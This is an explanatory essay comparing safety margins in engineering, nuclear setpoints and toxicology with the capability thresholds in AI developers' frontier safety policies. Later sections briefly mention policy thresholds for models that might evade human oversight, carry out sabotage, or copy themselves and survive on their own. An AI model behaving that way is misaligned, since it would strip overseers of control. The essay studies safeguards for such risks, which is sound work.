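Some engineers concluded decades ago that safety factors should be abandoned. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) argued that strength divided by load varies randomly, so a single value such as 1.5 only marks the middle of a distribution. It proposed that engineers instead use the probability of failure over the structure's planned life, which they can compare between structures. The example above is a good argument for this view, because doubling the deviations raised the risk from 0.3% to 8% while the safety factor stayed the same.

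Hansson replies first that engineers rarely have enough measurements to tell which distribution a material's strength follows. The choice of distribution matters little near the average but a great deal in the tails, where failures happen. In the example with a factor of 1.5 and the smaller deviations, replacing the normal distributions with lognormal ones, which have a longer upper tail, only changes the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. But if the engineers raise the average strength to 200, with a standard deviation of 20, the normal distributions give a failure probability of one in 260,000 and the lognormal ones give one in 2.2 million. The calculated risk depends more on the assumed distribution as the structure gets safer, and a few dozen tests could not show which distribution is right.

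Hansson also points out that a calculation cannot easily allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Suppose a shipbuilder has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are likely to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway.

A defender of probabilities could answer that the calculation should include the chance of error. Suppose the analysis puts the risk of sinking at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is badly wrong and the true risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility of error. Including that possibility is better than ignoring it, but the one in 1,000 is a guess, and the result depends almost completely on it.

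A fixed factor also involves guesses, because somebody had to choose 1.5 over 1.3 or 3. Experience supports the choice. Galambos, a professor of civil engineering, described safety factors as having evolved from past successes and failures, along with research on how structures behave. Clausen and Cantwell add that engineers adjusted some factors gradually, and that the detailed reasons are sometimes lost. A new field cannot rely on that experience. If an AI developer adopted a factor of 1.5 because aircraft use it, the number would be as much of a guess as a probability estimate.

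Engineers also learn less from structures that stand than from those that fail. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that most structures never collapse, so their real reserves of strength are generally unknown. Engineers may be building some of them far stronger than necessary without ever finding out. A lower bound in AI has the same weakness, although engineers at least have some collapses to study.

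Neither method does much about gross mistakes. If a contractor leaves out a beam, it hardly matters whether the designer used a safety factor of 1.4 or 1.5. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued that such mistakes are the greatest risk to public safety, and that attention to the exact size of safety factors hides this risk.

Doorn and Hansson (2011) concluded in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities help engineers decide which risks to tackle first and estimate how much a safety measure achieves, while safety factors guard against dangers whose probabilities can't be meaningfully estimated. This seems right, provided that nobody treats a safety factor as proof of safety.

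### How a nuclear plant sets its shutdown point

Designers use a safety factor to decide how strong to make an aircraft. A nuclear plant's automatic shutdown point is a closer match to an AI tripwire because it starts a safeguard when a measurement reaches a preset level, called the trip setpoint. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), US regulations require the safeguard to correct the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit, so the shutdown must take effect, not just begin, before that happens.

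Engineers work backwards from the safety limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the pressure of a reactor's coolant must never exceed 200 bar. The engineers simulate accidents to find the analytical limit, which is the highest pressure at which a shutdown can begin and still keep the reactor within the safety limit. The pressure keeps rising while the sensors respond and the control rods drop. If it can rise by 4 bar a second and the shutdown takes two seconds to stop the rise, the engineers subtract 8 bar, which gives an analytical limit of 192 bar.

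*Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), by the reactor designer Babcock & Wilcox, explains that the analytical limit normally assumes perfect instruments. A real sensor might show 188 bar when the pressure is already 192. If its error could be as large as 4 bar, the trip setpoint has to be at 188. The full margin below the safety limit is then 12 bar, with 8 for response time and 4 for instrument error.

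The 4 bar combines several sources of error. Suppose the sensor can be off by 2 bar, its drift since the last calibration can add another 2, and changes in temperature can add 1. These errors are random and independent, so they are unlikely to all reach their maximum in the same direction at once. Babcock & Wilcox's method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, √(2² + 2² + 1²), which is 3 bar. A bias always shifts the reading the same way, so a bias of 1 bar adds its full amount and brings the total to 4.

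How errors combine can be disputed. In an example from the NRC, a manufacturer expects a sensor to drift by 0.25% of its range every six months, and the plant calibrates it every 24 months. If the drift always goes in the same direction, the total is 1%. If the drift in each six-month period is independent of the others, the square-root method gives 0.5%. Regulators and industry have discussed which is right, since the choice affects how much margin the drift uses up.

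The standard that the NRC endorses also requires engineers to estimate a range that contains 95% of the errors for each type of random error, and to have enough data to be 95% confident in that range. If they have too little data, they must use a bounding estimate and document the reasons for it rather than leave the error out.

Before these rules, some plants had set their trip exactly at the permitted limit, which left no room for error, according to the standards body ISA (2000). Others had set it so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried it past the end, and the trip could no longer work. An AI tripwire would be useless in the same way if its test could not measure abilities near the danger line. The NRC revised its guidance in 1976 after plants reported that many setpoints had drifted outside their limits. Plants now check the setting regularly. If it has moved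 outside a narrow band in either direction, staff must evaluate the instrument before returning it to service, because even drift towards safety may mean that something is wrong.

A setpoint that is too cautious can cause needless shutdowns. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor shuts down for a day and its electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour, the operator loses $1.2 million in sales. Frequent unplanned shutdowns can also age the equipment, so extra caution about one danger may increase another.

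Plant operators have therefore resisted extra margin. When the NRC consulted on a draft of its guidance in 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to wording that allowed only a 2.5% chance of exceeding the analytical limit. A margin based on the range that contains 95% of errors meets that 2.5% limit, because the range leaves out 2.5% at each end and only errors in one direction make the shutdown late. Engineers need a margin of 1.96 standard deviations to limit the chance of a late shutdown to 2.5%, which makes the margin for random error about a fifth wider than the 1.645 they need for 5%, the multiple ICES uses for fish.

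### What engineers and toxicologists have in common

Toxicologists also use fixed numbers to protect people, dividing a dose tested on animals by what they call uncertainty factors. In *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006) compared this practice with engineers' use of safety factors and found no sign that the two disciplines had ever discussed their methods with each other.

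Engineers and chemical risk assessors face several of the same problems when they choose safety factors. Both have to separate natural variation from lack of knowledge. People differ in their sensitivity to a chemical, much as pieces of steel differ in strength. Further measurement can describe these differences but can't remove them. By contrast, if nobody knows how a chemical causes harm or how a new material fails, further research may settle the question. Both fields also have to consider the tails of distributions, where the most sensitive people and the weakest parts are found. In both, a larger safety factor can create new risks while it reduces the one it was meant for.

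Clausen and colleagues proposed that future research draw on experience from every field that uses safety factors. The distinction between variation and ignorance is probably the most useful part of their comparison for an AI tripwire. If a model's score varies between runs of a test, more runs will narrow the estimate of the score, but they will not show where the danger line is.

### Why the method works

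Engineers can measure the strength of a metal by pulling pieces of it apart in a machine and recording the force that breaks each one. Suppose they want a strength that at least 99% of pieces exceed, with 95% confidence. Without assuming anything about the distribution of strengths, they can break 299 randomly chosen pieces and use the strength of the weakest. The chance that all 299 would come from the strongest 99% is 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%. AI developers have no comparable set of failures to measure.

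Engineers also measure strength and load in the same units, on a scale where zero means no force, and a safety factor works only on such a scale. On the illustrative capability scale from 0 to 100, dividing a danger line estimated at 70 by 1.5 would put the tripwire at about 47. If testers had numbered the same levels from 100 to 200, the line would be at 170, and dividing by 1.5 would give about 113, which is 13 on the original scale. The same factor would then lead to safeguards on far weaker models, only because the testers had chosen a different zero. Subtracting a margin of 23 points instead would put the tripwire at the same level on both scales.

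## How do toxicologists turn a dose without observed harm into a limit?

Doses, like loads, start from a true zero, so it makes sense to divide them by a fixed number. But toxicologists may not poison people to find out how much of a pesticide is too much, so they cannot test to failure as engineers do with metal samples. They usually have to work out a limit for people from a dose that did no visible harm to laboratory animals. This evidence resembles a lower bound in AI, and toxicologists have about 70 years of experience with it.

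### From a harmless dose to a limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls its limit a reference dose. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) defines this as an estimate of how much of a chemical people, including sensitive groups, can take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The estimate may be off by perhaps a factor of ten.

Toxicologists first choose a starting dose. This is traditionally the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the animals showed no significant harm compared with untreated ones. If even the lowest tested dose did harm, they start from that dose instead. In the newer benchmark dose method, they fit a curve to the results at all doses, estimate the dose that produces a chosen response, such as illness in 10% of the animals, and start from the lower confidence limit of that dose.

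They then divide the starting dose by uncertainty factors, each allowing for a particular gap in knowledge. Suppose rats can eat 10 mg of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day for life without harm. Humans may be more sensitive than rats, so toxicologists divide by 10 and get 1 mg/kg. Some people may be more sensitive than others, so they divide by 10 again. The limit is then 0.1 mg/kg a day, or 7 mg a day for someone weighing 70 kg.

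An international expert committee used this method for nitrate, a food preservative. According to *Re‐evaluation of sodium nitrate (E 251) and potassium nitrate (E 252)*, it divided the dose that was harmless in rats, 370 mg/kg a day, by 100 to get a limit of 3.7 mg/kg. It also used human data on how much nitrate the body turns into nitrite, which is more toxic, to calculate an equivalent harmless dose of 40 mg/kg for people who convert the most. Because this figure already allowed for differences between people, the committee considered a factor of 10 sufficient, which gives a limit of 4 mg/kg, close to the one from the rat data.

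Toxicologists apply further factors for other gaps. The table combines EPA's standard values with exceptions from its expert-panel report, *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002).

| Gap in knowledge | Usual factor | Exceptions and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Animals to humans | 10 | 3 if a separate calculation already allows for how each species absorbs and processes the chemical |
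| Average people to sensitive people | 10 | 1 for nitrate and fluoride, where the data covered the most vulnerable children |
| Short study to lifetime exposure | 10 | Not needed after a lifetime study |
| Lowest harmful dose to harmless dose | 10 | The actual ratio in studies was often about 3 and occasionally 10 |
| Missing studies | 3 or 10 | 3 if a study of either prenatal harm or reproduction is missing, 10 if both are |

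An invented example from EPA shows how much judgement the method requires. Rats receive 1, 5 or 25 mg/kg a day for 90 days. At 25, they gain 20% less weight than untreated rats and develop fatty livers. At 5, they gain 2% less weight and have raised liver enzymes. EPA counts neither effect as harm, so the starting dose is 5. The factors for animals, sensitive people and a short study multiply to 1,000, which EPA lowers to 800 because the groups were unusually large, with 250 animals each. The reference dose is 5/800, or about 0.006 mg/kg a day. A toxicologist who counted the raised enzymes as harm would start from 1 and get a limit a fifth as high.

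If all five gaps needed a factor of 10, the combined factor would be 100,000. The 2002 panel thought this inappropriate, because evidence with so many gaps probably cannot support any limit. It recommended a maximum combined factor of 3,000 and advised EPA not to derive a reference dose if four or more gaps needed the full factor of 10.

### What "no effect observed" proves

A dose at which no animal falls ill in a study may still make some animals ill. If the true rate of illness is *p*, the chance that none of *n* animals falls ill is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

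(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 26%. If none of 50 does, it could be as high as 5.8%. For larger groups of *n* animals, this upper limit is close to 3/*n*, so about 300,000 animals would all have to stay healthy to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to AI trials. If 50 novices attempted a dangerous task with a model's help and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

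A "no effect" dose may have made some of the tested animals ill, because toxicologists count an effect only when treated animals differ from untreated ones by a statistically significant amount. Suppose 50 animals receive a chemical, 50 do not, and none of the untreated ones falls ill. If the chemical were harmless and five animals happened to fall ill, all five would be in the treated group only 2.8% of the time. With four sick animals, the figure is 5.9%, which just misses the usual 5% standard. At least five treated animals, or 10% of the group, must therefore fall ill to count as an effect. EPA also gives about 10% as the smallest effect that most long-term studies can detect. Even if the chemical gives each animal a 10% chance of falling ill, fewer than five of the 50 will do so 43% of the time. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013),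 a review in *Environmental Health*, reports that some doses without an "observed" effect had effects as large as 25%.

Limits for perchlorate, a rocket-fuel ingredient that contaminates drinking water, were based on seven people who took the lowest dose in a two-week study, 0.007 mg/kg a day. Their thyroids' average uptake of iodine did not fall significantly, although it fell in four of the seven. The US National Academy of Sciences treated that dose as having no effect and divided it by 10. Massachusetts later divided the same dose by 100.

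Using the NOAEL also favors weak studies. A small study is less likely to detect harm at any given dose, so it tends to produce a higher starting dose and a more permissive limit. A benchmark dose corrects this because its lower confidence limit is further down when the study is small. Suppose no animal falls ill at 10 mg/kg, and the chance of illness at dose *d* is 1 − exp(−*bd*), which is almost proportional to dose at low doses. The 95% lower confidence limit on the dose that makes 5% of animals ill is then 1.7 mg/kg if the study had 10 animals and 8.6 mg/kg if it had 50. Dividing by 100 gives limits of 0.017 and 0.086 mg/kg, whereas the NOAEL gives 0.1 mg/kg in both cases. With the benchmark dose, a company that wants a higher limit has a reason to pay for a larger study. Real studies include harmful doses as well, so the fitted curve also reflects how steeply harm rises with dose.

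A benchmark dose that makes 5% or 10% of animals ill is not itself safe, and the 2002 panel could not agree on whether a starting dose that makes an even larger share ill needs an extra factor.

### Why the limit is below the harmless dose

The cost-ratio rule never puts a tripwire below the lower bound, whereas a reference dose is typically one-hundredth of a dose that caused no observed harm. The limit is this low mainly because the tests use animals but the limit must protect people, and a dose harmless to rats may be above the danger line for a sensitive person. When toxicologists have good data on sensitive people, as they do for fluoride's effect on teeth, EPA accepts dividing the no-harm dose by as little as 1.

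An AI developer should therefore ask where the evidence for the lower bound came from. Suppose the illustrative bound of 40 came from models that the public used freely without safeguards. Those are the conditions the tripwire is meant to cover, so a toxicologist might accept a tripwire at 40. If the bound came from models behind filters, or from a trial in which novices worked with a harmless organism, the tripwire should be lower. It is hard to say how much lower, because AI developers have nothing like the databases in which toxicologists compare the same chemicals across species.

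### Is 100 too large or too small?

Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. According to *Dispelling urban myths*, the number was arbitrary and was originally meant to also cover the combined effects of the many chemicals in food. Much of the justification came later, as it did for the aircraft factor of 1.5. Toxicologists came to explain the number as 10 times 10, and by the early 1980s their explanation no longer included combined effects, though the total was still 100. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each 10 into one part for how the body processes a chemical and another for how sensitive its tissues are. Some of the data supported larger values, but Renwick chose ones that still multiplied to 100, which "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

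The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that regulators who make a cautious assumption at every step get a far more cautious result than they intend. Suppose a factor of 10 is enough for 95% of chemicals at each of four gaps, while the typical chemical needs no adjustment. If the adjustments are independent and follow lognormal distributions, multiplying the four factors gives 10,000, which is enough for 99.95% of chemicals, whereas a total of 100 would be enough for 95%. This is the square-root method that nuclear engineers use for random instrument errors, applied to logarithms. For *n* such gaps, a total of 10<sup>√*n*</sup> is enough for 95% of chemicals.

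Nichols and Zeckhauser also objected that the extra caution is uneven. Regulators add the most factors for the substances they know least about, so they may spend money on small, poorly understood risks while neglecting larger ones they understand well.

The compounding argument works only if each 10 is cautious, and *Dispelling urban myths* concludes that it is not. Small animals process most chemicals faster than people do, so a typical chemical tested on rats needs a factor of about 4 for body size alone. If the spread stays the same, this lowers the share of chemicals for which a total of 100 for two gaps is enough from 99% in the calculation above to slightly less than 95%. The review estimates from published data that 100 is too small for 15–20% of chemicals tested on rats. Other analyses put the share between under 5% and nearly 40%, depending heavily on the distributions they assume.

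People can also differ in sensitivity by more than a factor of 10. Protecting 99% of people with a genetic variant that slows their breakdown of certain drugs might require a factor of 52 for differences in processing alone. Several studies suggest that, for babies in their first two months, the standard factors for human differences are too small for about 30% of chemicals.

Part of the disagreement is about how much protection is enough. The EPA panel and the 2013 review both cite work by Renwick and a colleague on differences between people. The panel notes that a factor of 10 would protect more than 99% of people, and considers it sufficient in most cases. The review notes that this factor would leave 162 people in a million unprotected, about 16 times the one in 100,000 that some experts have proposed as an acceptable risk. A factor of 100 therefore looks moderate rather than extreme,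 although compounding becomes a serious problem when toxicologists multiply four or five factors.

The absence of observed widespread harm in exposed populations is weak evidence that the traditional factors are adequate, because a small increase in a common illness could easily go unnoticed. Some EPA scientists have nevertheless relied on this evidence to argue that the factors must be adequate.

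Regulators use much smaller margins to protect workers. *Use of Uncertainty Factors by the SCOEL* (Schenk and Johanson, 2010) examined 75 EU limits for chemicals in workplace air. The uncertainty factors that the EU's scientific committee stated averaged 4.6, but where it stated none, the average margin (the starting dose divided by the limit) was only 2.2. Smaller factors are partly reasonable because workers are healthier than the general population and breathe the chemicals only during working hours. But the margins were no larger when the committee said that data were lacking, which is hard to defend. Having to write a number down may have made the committee more cautious, since the researchers found no sign that it had stated factors mainly for the more difficult chemicals.

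Schenk and Johanson (2011), in *A quantitative comparison of the safety margins in the European indicative occupational exposure limits*, then applied the default factors from REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, to 88 of the committee's limits. The REACH margins were about six times larger on average, but for individual chemicals they ranged from 0.3 to 58 times the committee's margins. The researchers also described how a strict limit could backfire. Suppose two chemicals have the same industrial use and can cause the same severe illness, but the less toxic one also causes mild irritation at low doses. That chemical gets the lower limit, so employers may switch to the more toxic one.

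### A margin of 500 that failed

Drug developers have a similar problem when choosing the first human dose. They usually convert a harmless animal dose into an equivalent human dose and divide that by a safety factor. The US Food and Drug Administration advises a factor of at least 10, according to the trial protocol *The acute effect of beta-guanidinopropionic acid versus creatine or placebo in healthy men*.

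In March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg without harm. The usual method would have allowed a first human dose of about 1.6 mg/kg, but the developers chose 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times less than the monkeys had received. Within about 90 minutes the men became seriously ill as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals. All six had organ failure and needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of several fingers. Staff had dosed the men about ten minutes apart, which left little time to see how the first man reacted before dosing the others.

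The main problem was that the tolerated dose came from monkeys, not that 500 was too small. Researchers later found that the human immune cells behind the reaction carry the receptor that TGN1412 activates, while the equivalent cells in these monkeys do not. The monkeys could not have had the same reaction at any dose, so the dose they tolerated could not help predict what dose would cause it in humans.

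In 2007 the European Medicines Agency began advising developers of high-risk drugs to also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans before choosing a first dose. The estimate should use evidence such as tests on human cells and how strongly the drug binds to its target. If different methods give different starting doses, developers should generally use the lowest. They should also wait long enough after dosing each of the first volunteers to see any reaction before dosing the next.

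The new method would have led to a much lower dose of TGN1412. A drug occupies roughly *C*/(*C* + *K*) of its receptors, where *C* is its concentration and *K* is the concentration that occupies half of them. Later estimates suggest that the first dose occupied about 90% of the receptors, so *C* was about 9*K*. To occupy only 10%, *C* would have to be *K*/9, so the dose would have to be about 81 times lower.

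AI tests that rely on substitutes could fail in the same way. If a model is most dangerous when it helps trained biologists, a trial with novices may miss that danger completely, and setting the tripwire further below the trial's result would not fix this. Developers should also look for the earliest signs of the dangerous ability itself, as drug developers now look for the first biological effect.

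### When no dose is safe

When toxicologists set a reference dose, they assume that the body can repair or compensate for a small amount of damage. They do not assume this for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, because a change in a single cell could in principle start a tumour. European scientists used to advise keeping exposure to these chemicals as low as reasonably achievable, but that advice gave regulators no way to decide which chemical to deal with first.

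The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) therefore adopted the margin of exposure in 2005. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*, define it as

margin of exposure = reference point / estimated exposure.

For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, the reference point is normally the lower confidence limit of the dose that gives tumours to an extra 10% of animals. EFSA considers exposure to be of low concern if it is at least 10,000 times lower than this reference point. The 10,000 is the product of two factors of 100. The first covers the usual differences between species and between people. The second covers differences in how well people repair their DNA, and also allows for the reference point being a dose that already causes tumours.

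Aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that can contaminate nuts, has a reference point of 0.4 µg/kg a day, according to *Aflatoxin B1 levels, dietary exposure and cancer risk assessment*. A 70 kg person could therefore take in 0.0028 µg a day before the margin fell below 10,000.

Bennekou and colleagues stress that the margin does not directly measure risk. Nobody knows how risk changes with dose at very low doses. If risk were proportional to dose, a dose 10,000 times lower than one that gives tumours to 10% of animals would give them to one in 100,000. For these chemicals, "low concern" means that regulators can give them a lower priority, though they may still choose to reduce exposure. EFSA holds that, in principle, nobody should deliberately add such chemicals to food, whatever the margin.

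This approach suits AI if risk rises gradually, with no sharp danger line. A developer could use a model's distance from each tripwire to decide which dangers to work on first, without treating a model just below a tripwire as safe.

EFSA also combines the margins of different chemicals by adding their reciprocals and taking the reciprocal of the total. Two chemicals with margins of 10,000 each have a combined margin of 1/(1/10,000 + 1/10,000), or 5,000, so two exposures that are each of low concern may be a concern together. Similarly, if AI risks rise gradually, a model just below the thresholds for several dangers could be more dangerous overall than one that has crossed only one threshold.

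## What margins do AI safety policies contain, and why are so few of them numbers?

AI developers also want safeguards to start before a model becomes dangerous, but they rarely put a number on that margin. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, refers to a "safety buffer", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for "appropriate safety margins", but neither gives a size. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names no margin, although the company's first policy, in 2023, had one with a precise figure. The companies do leave some room for error, mostly through how they word their thresholds, lower thresholds that give warning, and what they do when test results are inconclusive.

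### Room in the wording

All three companies use capability thresholds as their main tripwires. Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, it analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need. A critical capability level is therefore close to Google's estimate of the danger line. Its only margin comes from being set at the minimum, since a model that barely has the necessary capabilities may still fail to help anyone cause severe harm.

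The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons look similar but differ in whom the model helps, what the company compares the model with, and how much harm counts.

| Policy | Who gets the help | Compared with | Harm in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale", with no figure |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Not stated | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
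| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, second of three tiers | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |

The choice of baseline matters because people already get help from existing models, so a tripwire fires earlier when new models are compared with older tools. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by three percentage points over the model before it, and the threshold is a rise of five points. No model will ever cross the threshold if the company compares each one with its predecessor, but the second model will cross it if the company compares every model with the tools of 2021.

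The danger line also depends on the size of the harm a company wants to prevent. A model could probably help someone kill 50 people well before it could help anyone cause another COVID-19, so a company that worries about the smaller event needs a lower tripwire. Part of the difference in the table arises because OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet California's and the EU's rules. Its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently.

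Phrases such as "significantly help" are even more open to interpretation. One evaluator might take this to mean doubling a novice's chance of success, while another might think it means a tenfold increase. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's arguments are adequate.

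### Thresholds that give warning

Of the three, only Google has a threshold that exists solely to provide a margin. Its alert thresholds are "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels, and they should fire if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. Google may also test more often or adjust the threshold if fast progress makes the margin inadequate.

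An alert threshold has to allow for the progress models can make between assessments, just as nuclear engineers allow for the seconds between a trip signal and the end of a pressure rise. Suppose a critical level sits at 70 on an illustrative scale from 0 to 100, and a company's models gain 2 points a month and are assessed every four months. A model that scores just under the alert threshold could gain 8 points before the next assessment, so the threshold has to be at 62 or lower. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, it has to be at 54 or lower. Google's framework gives neither an expected rate of progress nor a fixed interval between full assessments, so outsiders cannot work out whether "marginally earlier" is early enough.

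The April 2026 version of the framework also introduced lower "tracked capability levels", where a model might cause significant but not severe harm. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade human oversight. It assesses the risk that remains after safeguards at both tracked and critical levels, but requires a safety case, a structured argument that severe risks are acceptably low, only at critical levels. Like the ICES fishing rules, the framework starts a milder response at a lower level, so a false alarm is less disruptive.

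Anthropic has considered something similar for AI that automates research. Its policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards, but version 3.4 does not add any. The company had already softened one threshold. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not justify such safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation.

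OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The High level gives some warning of the Critical one, but it is also a tripwire itself, because OpenAI already expects a risk of severe harm there. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes preliminary evidence that its then-upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023.

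### When nobody can rule it out

As one example of a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This rule-out standard creates a margin whose size depends on the tests. Suppose the capability threshold is at 70 on the illustrative scale, but the company's best test can only show that a model is below the threshold if the model scores under 50. Safeguards then start at 50, a margin of 20 points. If a better test can do this for models up to 65, the margin falls to 5 points.

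Like the benchmark dose in toxicology, a margin of this kind gives a company that wants fewer restrictions a reason to pay for better evidence. Unlike a fixed number, it also widens automatically when testers know less. OpenAI adds some caution about the tests themselves by treating the result of a one-time elicitation as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find better tools and methods.

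However, anyone applying a rule-out standard has to decide how much doubt is too much. No test can exclude every possibility, so the standard could require safeguards on anything from almost no models to all of them, depending on how strictly it is read. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold.

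The burden of proof can also vary within a single policy. A model reaches Google's tracked level for evading oversight when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. The critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks have no such wording. If an assessment indicates that a model has not reached any level, Google deems its risk acceptable. An inconclusive test could therefore lead to more caution about a model that might evade oversight than about one that might help with a weapon, even though the weapons threshold concerns the more severe harm.

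Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, is low in a different way. A model crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects the developer's first safety argument to be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. The argument must become stronger as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic avoids needing a precise margin by setting the tripwire at "plausible" and requiring stronger safeguards as the danger grows.

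### The margin that Europe requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Measure 4.1 explicitly requires companies that sign the code to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, weaknesses in the assessment such as poor elicitation, and safeguards that fail or that people get around. It must be "appropriate", but the code does not specify its size.

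Measure 4.1 resembles a toxicologist's list of uncertainty factors, but without the numbers. To set a margin from it, a company would need to estimate each gap and decide how to combine the estimates. Suppose it puts the danger line at 70 on the illustrative scale, expects its model to gain up to 6 points before the next assessment, and thinks its tests may miss up to 5 points of ability. Adding the two gives a margin of 11 and a tripwire at 59. The square-root method that nuclear engineers use for random errors gives a margin of 7.8 and a tripwire at about 62. Adding is safer here because later improvements and weak elicitation both make the model more capable than its score suggests, so they behave like biases, which engineers add in full.

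Safeguard failure needs separate treatment because it matters mostly for models that have already crossed the tripwire. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in tests, a cautious company might assume that it will stop only 90% of those from determined attackers. The company would then have to find the model acceptable even if 10% of such requests got through, ten times the share in its tests.

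OpenAI's governance framework is its public summary of how it follows the code. The framework refers to "appropriate" margins, which is close to the code's own wording, and a company can evidently use that wording in public without committing to a figure.

### Measuring from models already in use

METR's template safety policy for less advanced developers bases its threshold on models that many people already use. A developer well behind the leaders can compare its own model with those, without having to know how capable a dangerous model would be. This comparison takes much less work than a trial with novices.

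On the illustrative scale, this puts the tripwire at 40, the lower bound, as the planetary boundaries approach would. The comparison is unfair if the older model ran behind filters on its owner's servers and the new developer plans to publish its weights. The leading company also cannot use this method for its newest model, because no stronger model is in use.

Anthropic has nevertheless used one of its own models as a reference point. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It wanted to avoid relying only on subjective assessments of whether a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Promising to write a report is much less burdensome than promising to stop, so Anthropic could set this tripwire just above a model it had already released.

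### The multiples that companies tried

The first company policies used fixed multiples of "effective compute", which combines the computing used in training with improvements in training methods. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests each time effective compute grew fourfold. It aimed for a 6× buffer, meaning that the tests should flag a model trained with a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while the tests ran. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, and Google DeepMind's aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

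These multiples were the closest thing AI has had to an engineer's safety factor. Compute has a true zero, so ratios of it are meaningful. The buffer could also be converted into time. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example, a sixfold increase takes nearly ten months and a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight. If a model falls just short of the trigger in one test, the company has about two months after the next test before its models reach the danger line. If the pace of progress doubles, it has about one month.

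Anthropic dropped the 6× buffer in October 2024. Its review of the first year found that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that available methods could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic said its staff had instead relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

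The same revision removed a rule that testers should use 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation. Anthropic replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. It also began requiring tests after every six months of improvements to a trained model instead of every three, because teams had been testing often rather than thoroughly. These are reasonable complaints about the particular numbers, but weaker grounds for having no number at all, since an informal estimate of the distance to a threshold is just as uncertain and harder for outsiders to check.

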